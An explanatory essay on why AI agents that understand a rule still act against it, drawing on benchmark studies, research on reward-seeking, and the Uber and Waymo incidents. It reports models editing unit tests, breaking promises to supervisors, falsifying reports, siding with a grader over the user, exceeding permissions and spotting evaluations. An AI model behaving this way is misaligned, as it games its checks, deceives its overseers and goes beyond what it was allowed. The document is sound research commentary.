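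Deb and Krishnan built a reference policy to measure the value of a correct diagnosis. It receives the same weekly observations as the models, updates the probability of each hidden problem, simulates about 200 possible futures and picks the cheapest action. In an earlier retail benchmark, the reference could see hidden facts, so a model's shortfall reflected both missing information and bad decisions. Deb and Krishnan give a model a score of 1 if its costs match those of their reference policy, and 0 if they match those of a simple rule that tops up the stock to a fixed level and ignores all symptoms.

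| Model | Problems detected | Average delay in weeks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 | -0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 | -0.23 |

All four models noticed most problems within a week. The two that noticed them soonest still did worse than the rule that ignored them.

The models made opposite mistakes, ordering too little or too much. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly diagnosed port congestion but ordered nothing, even after two weeks without stock, because it was counting on 104 units in transit, many of which were stuck in that congestion. In another, DeepSeek-V4-Pro ordered 80 units in response to a two-week canal closure, although 117 were already on their way and customers bought only about 20 a week.

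However, these models identified the problem and then planned badly, which isn't the same as breaking a stated rule, because the prompt explained how the simulation worked without recommending a strategy. Missing knowledge may also explain part of their worse performance, since the reference policy had the true probabilities of each problem starting and ending, while the models had only a description in words. Deb and Krishnan also found that 34 to 43% of correctly diagnosed weeks during long disruptions ended with too little stock. But all four models ran short more often in weeks they diagnosed correctly than in weeks they missed, probably because severe problems are easier to notice and more likely to cause shortages.

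Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, tested more directly how well systems read a situation. They studied 17 fast systems that pick an action from a list without writing any reasoning, and GPT-6.1, which reasons first. They used 19,663 situations from sources such as customer-service conversations, coding records and ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. For each situation, they asked the system for its next action and, separately, for facts such as what the agent was carrying. The six most accurate systems answered every factual question correctly in 73 to 85% of the cases where they chose a wrong action.

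JEV, one of the fast commercial systems, had every fact right in 73% of the cases where it chose wrongly. That share is high because JEV got all the facts right in 83% of situations, so about 83% of its errors would have followed correct reading even if reading had no effect on its choices. Comparing error rates is more informative. JEV chose wrongly 38% of the time when it had at least one fact wrong, and still did so 21% of the time when it had every fact right.

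Some actions were also wrongly counted as errors. When Li, Krishnan and Padman replayed the errors GPT-6.1 made after reading correctly, the chosen action was as good as the official answer in 34% of the ALFWorld cases and 96% of the cases from a set of text-based cooking games. In other cases, the factual questions may not have covered the fact that mattered.

### Getting from the rule to the action

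Li, Krishnan and Padman wrote 1,200 situations in which the questions covered everything the decision required. Each situation had a numbered list of four rules, a default action and an instruction to apply the first rule whose condition held. A log of past events established eight facts. Four determined which rule applied, and the other four were distractions that each suggested a plausible action the rules did not call for.

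JEV answered nearly all the questions about the four relevant facts correctly. It chose the right action every time when given a plain list of the facts instead of the log, but only 79% of the time when working from the log. It could read the facts and apply the rules, but it often failed when it had to do both at once. This gap varied widely between fast systems. Gemma-4-31B was right 99% of the time from the log, while SimpleJev-27B fell from 100% with the list to 55% with the log.

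GPT-6.1 scored 93% from the log, and its errors were of a different kind. It had all four relevant facts right in only 26 of its 86 wrong decisions, so most of its mistakes came from misreading the log.

*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) found failures of inference in models that write out their steps. The models played Texas Hold'em poker, and before each action they had to write down their *equity* (roughly, their chance of winning), the *pot odds*, a rule and a decision. The pot odds are the cost of staying in divided by the size of the pot after that payment. With 15 chips in the pot and 10 to pay, they are 10/25, or 0.4. Under the rule, a player folds if the equity is below the pot odds, raises if it exceeds them by more than 0.05, and otherwise calls (pays to stay in).

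Claude Haiku 4.5 played 150 hands, and Wang could classify 653 of its errors. In 37.8% the model had misjudged its equity, and 28.8% were decisions near a threshold. In the other 33.4% the inputs were plausible and the model had stated the rule correctly, but its decision did not follow the rule. In one case it gave its equity as 0.42 and the pot odds as 0.167, which required a raise, but it called, citing the hand's "marginal strength".

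The same kind of error made up only 8.4% of the classified errors of DeepSeek-Reasoner, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. More than half of its errors came from misjudging equity. The gap therefore depends heavily on the model, and two models with similar overall scores could need different fixes.

"Stated the rule correctly" is also an easy criterion to meet in this experiment, because the prompt contained the rule and the models only had to copy it. Copying a rule doesn't show that a model treats it as binding.

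### When a pattern beats an instruction

A language model may work out the right action and still choose a familiar one. Deb and Krishnan cite an earlier study in which language models did simple gambling tasks. The models gave a correct rationale for 87% of their decisions, but often still took the option that had paid best so far instead of the one their reasoning supported.

The test in which Gopher asked "What's 6?" shows how quickly such a habit can form. Shah and colleagues kept the model's weights fixed, and the habit came only from ten worked examples in the prompt, each with two unknown variables. They then tested the model on expressions with zero, one, two or three unknowns.

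The model did well with one unknown and with three, so it had not just learned to ask two questions. It failed only when there were no unknowns, because it asked a needless question anyway. Its arithmetic was still correct. When the user answered that question with "6", it replied that 6 + 2 is 8. Shah and colleagues describe its apparent goal as asking at least one question before answering, which fits every example in the prompt.

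The examples conflicted with the written instruction only when an expression contained no unknowns. As with the crate rule, but on a smaller scale, the written rule covered a case that none of the examples did. Newer models than Gopher have had much more training in following instructions, so the same prompt might not mislead them.

Current systems can still choose an old action after the facts change, though. Li, Krishnan and Padman edited one field in a customer's record so that the company's policy now required a different action. JEV, Gemma-4-31B and two other strong systems answered every factual question about the edited records correctly, but in 83 matched cases they switched to a different action only 22 to 57% of the time. The highest rate for any system was 72%. The systems may have kept the old action because the rest of the conversation still pointed to it.

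### Carrying out the decision

In the poker study, Claude Haiku 4.5 acted against its stated decision only 0.7% of the time, and DeepSeek-Reasoner did so 1.4% of the time. Wang obtained these figures by having the models write their decision on a separate line. When a program instead guessed the decision from phrases such as "should raise", the measured rate for Haiku was 26.4%, mostly because the model mentioned several options before settling on one. An apparent gap between words and actions can therefore come from how researchers extract a model's conclusion.

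Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, looked inside the model instead. They placed gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, in a 9 × 9 grid with walls, a key, a locked door and a goal, and recorded 3,194 moves. They trained *probes*, small classifiers that read the agent's position, and whether it had the key and had opened the door, from the activity inside the network. They also inferred how much the model valued each state from the moves it chose. For each move a, they then calculated

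$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\hat q}\left[g(T(s,a'))\right] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\hat q}\left[g(T(s,a))\right]$$

Here $\hat q$ is the belief that the probes read from the network, a probability for each possible state s. T(s, a) is the state that follows from taking action a in s, and g is the inferred value of that state. R, the *belief-action gap*, is the value the agent loses by not taking the best action given its own belief.

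Suppose an apple agent thinks there is an 80% chance that the path to its right is clear and a 20% chance that it has a crate. Moving right is worth 1 if the path is clear and -9 if there is a crate, so its expected value is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (-9) = -1. If moving up is worth 0.7 and the agent moves right anyway, R is 0.7 - (-1) = 1.7.

On average, R was 0.467 when the experimenters made the model move without reasoning and 0.268 after it had reasoned. The probes identified the model's exact position on the grid in 34.8% of test cases before reasoning and 13.1% afterwards. If R is a valid measure, reasoning brought the model's moves more into line with its beliefs without making those beliefs more accurate.

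The size of the drop in R is less certain. The model had four moves to choose from, and the inferred values predicted only 29% of its moves before reasoning and 45% afterwards. Okcu and colleagues fitted the two sets of values separately, so part of the drop may reflect a better fit rather than better decisions.

They also asked the model about its surroundings. In three illustrative cases, it correctly reported a wall in one direction and then moved that way. This is very close to recognising a crate and then stepping on it, but three selected cases don't show how often it happens. In a larger sample of 682 occasions when the model's preferred move changed during its reasoning, the accuracy of its answers about its surroundings changed on only 14. The model evidently changed its mind for some reason other than correcting a fact.

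### Telling the explanations apart

These failures have at least four possible causes. The model may fail to combine facts it has read, get distracted by something irrelevant, hedge, or follow a habit. A single error rarely reveals the cause, but changing one thing about the task sometimes does.

In the situations with numbered rules, Clef-27B, an open-weight fast system, mainly followed distractions, while JEV had trouble gathering scattered facts before applying the rules. Clef was right about 59% of the time when it worked from the log. Removing only the four distracting facts raised its accuracy to 92%, but JEV's by just 8 points. A summary of the relevant facts raised JEV's accuracy from 79% to 97%. A summary of the distracting facts lowered it to 75%, so the extra text alone did not account for the gain. In half of its 251 errors, JEV skipped a rule whose condition held and applied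 a later one.

Wang attributes the poker errors to hedging. In 99.5% of the cases where Claude Haiku 4.5 misapplied the rule, it acted more cautiously than the rule required, whereas a model that was bad at comparing numbers should err in both directions. But this figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because when the rule requires a raise, every possible mistake is a cautious one. If nobody has bet, the pot odds are zero and the rule requires a raise with almost any hand. The percentage therefore depends partly on how often such situations came up.

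Wang's follow-up experiment is more convincing. It added an instruction to apply the rule mechanically, without reconsidering the quality of the hand. Misapplications fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%, and agreement with the reference action rose from 60.6% to 68.8%. The model could evidently make the comparison correctly in many of the cases it had previously got wrong. It is harder to tell whether those earlier errors reflected excessive caution or better judgment, because always raising with a small advantage is poor poker, and Wang describes the rule as a fixed reference point, not an ideal strategy.

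Caution can lead a model to break a rule in other settings too. In some customer-service cases, the right next step was to take an action in the company's system, usually one the customer had just confirmed. GPT-6.1 wrote back to the customer instead in 16.7% of these cases, and four of the other systems did so in 2.8 to 7.0%. Both examples involve rules that require the model to act. The same caution would help the model comply with a ban, such as the crate rule.

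Habit is the hardest cause to isolate. Gopher's needless question is the clearest case, because the model failed only where the examples conflicted with the instruction. But models sometimes follow a written rule even when it conflicts with what they learned earlier. In the cooking games, Li, Krishnan and Padman changed the usual rules of cooking and stated the new ones in the text. JEV, Clef, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B followed the new rules in 90 to 99% of situations. The customer-service results show that systems can respond well to a changed rule but badly to a changed fact that alters how an existing rule applies.

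### What narrows the gap

Reasoning before acting often helps. Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Knowing to Acting* with tasks in which a model has to decide whether it needs an external tool, such as a weather service, or can answer from its own knowledge. In one part, the model listed the tools it needed without using any. In the other, it worked on the task freely while the experimenters recorded which tools it used. The gap between judgment and action is the percentage of tasks on which the model judged correctly but acted wrongly, minus the percentage on which it judged wrongly but acted correctly.

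| Model | Gap on tasks that need a tool | Gap on tasks that need none |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, without reasoning | 42.6 | -37.2 |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 2.0 | 6.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, without reasoning | 10.0 | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 3.9 | 33.7 |
| GPT-5 | 15.8 | 35.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.5 | 10.3 |

On tasks that needed a tool, both versions of Qwen3-235B nearly always named the right ones. Without reasoning, the model named the right tools but failed to use them properly on 43.9% of the tasks, and used the right tools properly without having named them on 1.3%, a gap of 42.6 points. With reasoning, the gap nearly disappeared. DeepSeek-R1 also reasons, but its gap was even larger. This may be because it is bad at making tool calls, rather than at deciding which tools to use.

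The pattern changed on tasks that needed no tool. On 42% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning correctly judged that it needed no tool but called one anyway. Qwen3-235B without reasoning usually named tools it didn't need but then often solved the task without calling any, so a negative gap isn't a sign of good judgment either.

The crate rule also requires holding back, so the near-zero gap on tasks that need a tool may lead us to overestimate how well a reasoning model would follow it. But an unnecessary tool call usually wastes only a little time, and a model might hold back more reliably if the prompt forbade the action.

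Okcu and colleagues found that one sentence of written reasoning can change which move a model prefers. They cut the model's reasoning off partway and added a sentence claiming that its second-choice move was the right one. When the model's probability for the move it would eventually have made was below 0.7 at the cutoff, the added sentence changed its preference every time. Even when that probability was 0.95 or above, the preference changed in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed it only 9.6% of the time. This suggests that a model is more likely to obey the crate rule if it restates the rule just before moving, but that a mistaken sentence in the same place could be just as persuasive.

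Fast systems can get some of the same benefit without reasoning at length. Li, Krishnan and Padman asked JEV the factual questions first and then added its answers to the decision request, which raised its accuracy on the numbered rules from 79% to 97%. When ordinary code applied the rules to the answers, JEV's accuracy reached 99.6% and Clef's reached 100%. GPT-6.1 gained almost nothing from seeing its own answers, because most of its mistakes were misreadings and its answers contained the same errors. In the apple world, a designer could ask the model whether the next cell contains a crate and pass the answer to a shield.

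This works only if someone can write the rule as code and knows which questions to ask. On 644 household situations from ALFWorld, giving JEV a list of relevant facts raised its accuracy by 5 points. Telling it the next sub-goal, such as fetching a particular object, raised accuracy by 16, but JEV could identify that sub-goal by itself only two thirds of the time. When the agent had already seen one needed object but not another, a list of places still to search lowered Gemma-4-31B's accuracy from 66% to 34%, because the model went searching instead of fetching the object it had seen.

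In the poker study, putting the rule in the prompt did not reliably help. Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with the reference action 54.6% of the time with a rule in its prompt and 53.1% without one, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did worse with the rule. But this version of the prompt allowed a player with a strong hand to call or raise, while the reference usually required a raise, so a model could follow the prompt and still disagree with the reference. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether models obey written rules. In Boat Race, stating a goal in the prompt improved a model's score, though not to the level of a stronger model.

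### Familiar rules and new ones

Most of these studies use familiar rules and situations. Poker odds, household chores, customer service and walls in a maze all appear in the text that language models learn from. The models still made mistakes, so reading a rule is not enough to ensure that a model follows it, even when the subject is well known. But the failures don't show that a new rule would be harder to follow, because the studies rarely compare familiar rules with unfamiliar ones.

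The changed cooking rules come closest to such a comparison, and most systems followed them. They were only partly new, since the games still involved ordinary food and kitchen equipment. A fairer test of the crate rule would apply the same ban to a familiar hazard and an invented object, with the same layout and route to the apple. If a model identified both objects equally well but broke the ban on the invented one more often, novelty would be a likely cause of the extra failures.

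## Does knowing how it is scored make a model obey the scoring rule?

A language model can learn about its own reward function from text. Its training data may include papers on how companies score their models, and some models find and read the grading script while working on a task. A model could therefore learn about the -10 penalty for crates without ever receiving it. The proof that an untriggered penalty leaves the policy unchanged doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the agent learns about the reward function only from the rewards it collects.

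The statement "the grader deducts ten points for touching a purple crate" describes the scoring but doesn't instruct a model to avoid purple crates. It gives the model a reason to avoid them only if the model's choices depend on its expected score, or if the model treats the deduction as evidence of what people want. Researchers disagree about whether training produces models whose choices depend on their score.

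### Does training on reward make reward the aim?

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argued that knowing how it is scored usually doesn't make a model obey the scoring rule. He calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it earns a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward. He bases his argument on the effect of reward during training, which is to strengthen the computations in the network that led to it.

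Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Before each press, the robot's network was probably processing trash, the can and how to grip things, so the press strengthens those computations. The robot may later learn that the button changes its network. But no press has ever strengthened a computation aimed at getting the button pressed, so the robot has no reason to seize the button. By the same argument, the +1 for apples strengthens computations that move the agent towards red cells, not computations aimed at raising the score. An apple agent trained this way would have no reason to follow the line about crates even if it could read the reward code.

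Selecting policies for earning reward need not produce a policy that aims at reward. Turner's essay gives the example of an agent that gets reward only at a goal, where the goal is the only red object. Training then favours reaching red objects just as strongly as it favours earning reward. Similarly, evolution selected for passing on genes, yet people don't make that their main aim, and the CoinRun agents were selected for reward but learned to run right. The first commenter beneath Turner's essay agrees that trained policies probably don't purely optimise anything, but is sceptical of the rest because training typically searches for policies that achieve a lot of reward. A policy that aims at reward should do well in that search, but Turner's example already shows that a policy that aims at red objects could do equally well.

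The answer is less convincing for a model that trains on thousands of tasks. Running right earns reward in one game, whereas working out what the grader rewards can help on almost any task. Turner acknowledged that many kinds of tasks might each strengthen reward-based computations, but he thought such a mix would favour simply doing the rewarded activities just as strongly.

Another objection is that some agents do aim at reward, such as planners that score their options with the reward code. Turner accepts this for AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as a reward maximiser, but he doesn't think real trained systems become more like it as they improve. In a note added in 2023, he limits the essay to policy gradient methods without a model of the environment. A language model trained this way is not designed as a planner, but it does roughly what a planner does if it reasons in words about what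 the grader will check and then picks an answer to match.

Turner has since withdrawn one of his arguments. In 2022 he saw no reason for an agent early in training to connect putting trash away with reward, any more than with the colour of the wall, so training would have no thoughts about reward to strengthen. By 2025 he had realised that language models are different, because they have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. He now considers reward optimizers more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce one unprompted.

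### Teaching a model what its grader wants

Experimenters can test this by changing what a model has learned about its grader and seeing whether its behaviour changes. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this with models from OpenAI and others in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. An earlier experiment they mention, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), used documents to teach models what reward models prefer, and the models then behaved accordingly. So a description of a scoring rule can influence behaviour, but that alone doesn't reveal the motive, because a model might follow the description to earn reward or because it infers that people want what the rule rewards.

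Højmark and colleagues call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. This definition is broader than Turner's because it doesn't require the model to value reward for its own sake or to give up the task to get it.

Their method builds on *synthetic document fine-tuning*. A language model writes thousands of articles, memos and other texts set in a world where some claim is true, and the model under test trains on them as it would on ordinary text. The technique has other uses. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), for example, describes documents, built around 11 key facts, that were meant to make Qwen3.5-27B produce a particular marker in its outputs. Højmark and colleagues left descriptions of model behavior out of their documents, because the model under test might simply have imitated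 those descriptions.

The researchers began with coding style choices that don't affect whether a program works, such as single or double quotation marks. Each set of about 4,600 documents described the preferences of one authority: an automated OpenAI grader, users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law.

The first version of the experiment failed. It used models that Højmark and colleagues had trained to please one authority, and it taught each model a single authority's preference through documents. Behaviour changed by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read about the EU law, concluded that the leadership must want to comply with it, and changed its code.

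The experimenters therefore set two authorities against each other. One copy of a model learned that the grader prefers a certain style while another authority prefers the opposite, and a second copy learned the reverse. They then compared how often each copy used that style:

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

Here $p_1$ is the share of the first copy's answers that use the style, and $p_2$ is the same share for the second copy. Each logarithm is the *logit* of its share. The logit makes changes near 0% or 100%, where a share has little room to move, comparable with changes in the middle. A positive Δ means the model sides with the grader.

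Højmark and colleagues applied this to four checkpoints (saved versions) from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints followed the grader more, whichever authority it conflicted with. When two other authorities conflicted, the checkpoints' tendency to follow one over the other changed comparatively little. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

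### A rule learned only from documents

In another test, Broken Promises, a model can finish a coding task only by using a restricted tool, and it must promise a supervisor not to use that tool. One copy of each checkpoint had learned from documents that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy had learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Gap in logits |
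|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The 9% is the most relevant figure for an untriggered rule, because this copy had only read that the grader rewards honesty, and no reward had ever enforced that preference. It kept its promise 91% of the time, even though the same documents said the leadership wanted the task finished. The 87% is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it read any documents, so the documents greatly reduced a well-established behaviour in one copy and left it almost unchanged in the other.

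The early checkpoint shows why the comparison needs both copies. Its rate fell well below the starting level whichever grader the documents described, probably because all the documents drew attention to honesty. Testing only the copy whose documents described the honest grader would have made much of that fall look like obedience to the grader. Results were similar in a second test, where a model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports.

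Learning to cheat in training seems to make models more sensitive to the grader. Redwood Research, a non-profit, trained two models on coding tasks, where they learned to edit the unit tests that scored them. For one style choice on short Python tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points. The documents may have had less effect on Kimi K2.5 because they described OpenAI's grader and the model comes from another company. Redwood also thought Kimi K2.5 had learned the cheating less deeply.

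The method works best on models whose aims are already known. When Højmark and colleagues tried it on models they had deliberately trained, it correctly identified those trained to please the grader or the leadership on all four main tests, but the one trained to please users on only one. They attribute this to weak training of that model, since the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards pleasing the grader.

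The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run, mostly on short tasks. Højmark and colleagues considered several other explanations for the rise, including that later checkpoints might absorb documents better, and found none of them adequate. Their documents about honesty described situations much like the test. A model that has read one line about a crate penalty in a long document might make less use of that line.

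### Why stating the rule in the prompt is a poor test

Putting the grader's preference in the prompt would be much easier. Højmark and colleagues tried this too, and the o3 checkpoints shifted towards the grader's preferred style. But the checkpoints often ignored the stated preferences unless the prompt also told them to think about each authority's wishes. The prompting results also didn't show the increase over training seen with the documents.

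One problem is that a model may recognise a conflict between named authorities as a test. In one transcript, a model decided to side with users because it thought the graders would reward that, so it gave the same answer an obedient model would. GPT-5.5 was especially sensitive to such cues. When the user's message contained the conflict, its two gaps in the grader's favour were 19 and 40 percentage points. Adding the short task label "subtle_bug" changed them to -9 and -5.

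Another possible reason is that the late checkpoint was worse at following instructions in general, as a separate benchmark showed. Testing a model with prompts that state a preference partly measures how well it responds to prompts, so the late checkpoint's gaps could shrink even if its tendency to seek reward had grown.

A stated scoring rule can still override a user's request. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, includes an example in which a user asks a late o3 checkpoint for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt indicates that a grader rewards even numbers, and the model answers 4. This is close to the choice in Turner's definition, since the model gave up the requested task for the reward. But it is a single selected transcript, and his definition requires an agent to choose this way reliably.

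### When the model can repeat the rule but doesn't use it

Documents can also teach a model to state a claim without making it act on it. In early experiments, Højmark and colleagues found that their models answered direct questions about the grader correctly but often didn't use that knowledge in coding tasks. They changed the training recipe so that the models would recall the knowledge more readily, but in some tasks the models still rarely did. A model that ignores a scoring rule may therefore have failed to recall it during the task, which is one form of the knowing-doing gap.

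Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a different limit. They studied models that learn to cheat on coding tests and then misbehave in unrelated ways, such as framing a colleague. Telling a model during training that cheating is acceptable in this setting can prevent the wider misbehaviour. To test whether training on documents beforehand could prevent it too, Jose and Stastny trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 56,000 documents that described cheating as a useful way for developers to find faults in their tests.

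The model seemed convinced, as it spoke more favourably of cheating, maintained that view in debate and approved more of its own cheating answers. Jose and Stastny then used reinforcement learning on coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, and the model learned to cheat. It scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misbehaviour in four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that had not been given the documents. The documents had apparently increased misbehaviour, though part of the difference existed before the reinforcement learning, because the documents alone caused some misbehaviour in one of the tests. When they put the same message in the training prompts of models that had not been given the documents, misbehaviour stayed close to the level of models that never learned to cheat.

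Documents did have a predictable effect when they introduced a new connection. After reading texts that linked cheating with particular ethical stances, models that learned to cheat also adopted those stances. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents don't easily override a connection the model already has, such as the one between cheating and bad behaviour. This is mildly encouraging for the crate rule, because most text doesn't connect purple crates with anything. A rule that contradicts what a model has already read, such as a penalty for touching apples, would probably be harder to teach this way.

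Further training can also weaken the effect. Korbak and colleagues (2026), cited by Jose and Stastny, found that the effects of training on documents about alignment often don't survive later training or carry over to more realistic tests. A company that put its scoring rules into a model's training text would therefore need to check the model again after each later stage of training.

### Using crates to tell the motives apart

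Suppose a language model was trained on grids without crates. It now reaches a fork where a short and a long path lead to the same apple, and a crate lies on the short one. A reward-seeking model takes the path it expects to score higher. An instruction-following model does what it thinks the user wants, and a habit-driven model takes the short path because that always worked in training.

| What the model has learned | Reward-seeking | Instruction-following | Habit-driven |
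|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about crates | Short | Short | Short |
| The grader deducts 10 for a crate; the user's view is unknown | Long | Probably long | Short |
| The grader deducts 10; the user wants the short path anyway | Long | Short | Short |
| The grader ignores crates; the user forbids touching them | Short | Long | Short |
| The grader deducts 10; the user forbids touching them | Long | Long | Short |

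The obvious experiment compares a model that knows about the deduction with one that doesn't, as in the top two rows. This comparison can identify the habit-driven model but can't distinguish the other two, because an instruction-following model may reasonably infer from the deduction that the user wants crates left alone. The bottom row can't distinguish them either, although designers usually aim for that situation, in which the reward function and the instructions agree.

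Telling all three models apart requires both rows where the grader and the user disagree. If the user wants the short path and the grader penalises it, only the reward-seeking model takes the long path. If the user forbids crates and the grader ignores them, only the instruction-following model takes the long path. The experimenter should report both results rather than just the difference between them, because very different models would have a difference of zero. A model that avoids any object it has read a warning about would take the long path both times, a habit-driven model would take the short path both times, and a third model might side with the grader half the time and with the user the other half.

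Another check is to change the size of the deduction. Suppose the user always forbids walking over crates, but the deduction for doing so falls from 10 points to 0.1. As in the planner example, the short path then scores slightly higher than the long one. A reward-seeking model that works this out starts walking over the crate, while an instruction-following model still goes around it.

It would be safer to teach the model about the grader through documents than through the prompt, since the prompt could reveal the test. The experimenter should also ask each copy afterwards what the grader does about crates. If a copy can't answer, its choice of the short path is not evidence of habit.

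To show a designer how far to trust a model that passes, the experimenter could repeat the test after convincing the model that nobody is scoring it. An instruction-following model should still obey the user's ban. A reward-seeking model that had avoided every crate because it expected a deduction would no longer have a score to lose by taking the short path.

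## Which failures of deployed systems fit this pattern?

Several failures of real systems resemble the purple crate case, but investigators have not established in any of them that the rule never came up in training. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was crossing away from a crosswalk, Waymo taxis drove past stopped school buses, and two OpenAI models exceeded their permissions. In the driving cases, most of the evidence points to other causes.

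When a system breaks a rule, that is only weak evidence that the rule was missing from its training. Austin's school district reported thousands of vehicles illegally passing its stopped buses in one school year. Officials said that human drivers accounted for the vast majority, according to the trade publication School Bus Fleet. Those drivers had presumably learned the rule and encountered many school buses.

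Four questions help to diagnose a case:

- Where, if anywhere, did someone write the rule down?
- Did training or design cover the situation?
- Did the system recognise the situation?
- Was the resulting behaviour competent?

For the apple agent, the rule is in the reward code, no training grid contains a crate, the agent has never learned to link purple cells with a penalty, and it takes an efficient route to the apple. A different answer to any of the questions suggests a different explanation. If nobody wrote the rule into the system, the designers left it out, as with the lava in Lavaland. If the system misread the scene, the problem is perception, although missing training data may have caused the misreading. If it read the scene correctly but another written goal outweighed the rule, its objectives conflicted. The question about training is usually the hardest for outsiders to answer,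 because the answer depends on records that companies seldom publish.

### A pedestrian away from the crosswalk

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

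| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
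| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the software changed an object's classification, it discarded its record of where the object had been and predicted the object's path only from its presumed goal. It normally assumed that vehicles and bicycles in a lane would continue along it, but it assigned no goal to unknown objects and treated them as stationary. Until 1.2 seconds before impact, the software therefore never predicted that the woman would cross into the car's path.

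An earlier correct prediction would have let the car stop in time. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was about 243 feet from the point of collision. It could have stopped in about 140 feet, even though the software limited braking to 7 m/s² and let it increase by no more than 5 m/s² each second. At 1.2 seconds before impact it was too late, because reaching full braking alone would have taken 1.4 seconds. The software then delayed any braking for one second, a pause Uber had added to avoid violent reactions to false alarms. After the pause, it sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown, because its design did not allow hard braking just to make a crash less severe.

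The system did have a rule that required it to change its plan if an object's predicted path crossed the car's. But for most of the approach, the predicted path was wrong. The crash is therefore more like the case of the planner whose map reader labels a crate as floor than the case of the trained policy that ignores a penalty.

The design had some provision for jaywalkers, although one sentence in NTSB's account suggests otherwise. In it, NTSB attributes the failure to classify the woman as a pedestrian to her crossing away from a crosswalk, and adds that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". But NTSB also explains that the software could predict such a crossing for someone it continuously classified as a pedestrian, and the system never achieved a stable classification of the woman. It is reasonable to guess that the classifier had too few training examples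 of people pushing bicycles across a road at night, but NTSB's explanation concerns the system's design, not its training data.

Uber had little warning from its earlier driving. Its test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and none of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents it recorded in autonomous mode involved hitting a pedestrian. After the crash, Uber changed how the system combined its sensor data and made it keep an object's history when the classification changed. Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have identified the woman and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before impact (Fortune, 2019). This supports the view that the software was at fault, but Uber changed several parts at once, so we can't tell which change mattered most.

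The NTSB named the human operator's failure to watch the road because of her phone, rather than the software, as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors. The operator had looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. Uber's system also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever it was driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's path and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

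### Taxis that stopped and then drove on

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its stop signals and to remain stopped. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly broke such rules in Austin and Atlanta. After media reports, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), on October 17.

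In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, Waymo explained why its cars sometimes drove on while a school bus's lights were still flashing. The cars had a feature that kept them from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release of August 20, 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, a car stopping or stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on.

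If Waymo is right, this was a conflict between objectives, set off by a prediction error. The cars had a working response to school buses, since they slowed or stopped before moving off again. An agent whose rule about school buses had never come up in training would have had no reason to stop.

The case does resemble the crate in a smaller way, though. According to Waymo, the feature for priority vehicles existed before August, but the behaviour appeared only with the new release. The old software may rarely or never have triggered that feature in front of a stopped school bus, in which case nobody had seen the two rules conflict. Waymo doesn't say how often it had tested the combination, so this is an inference.

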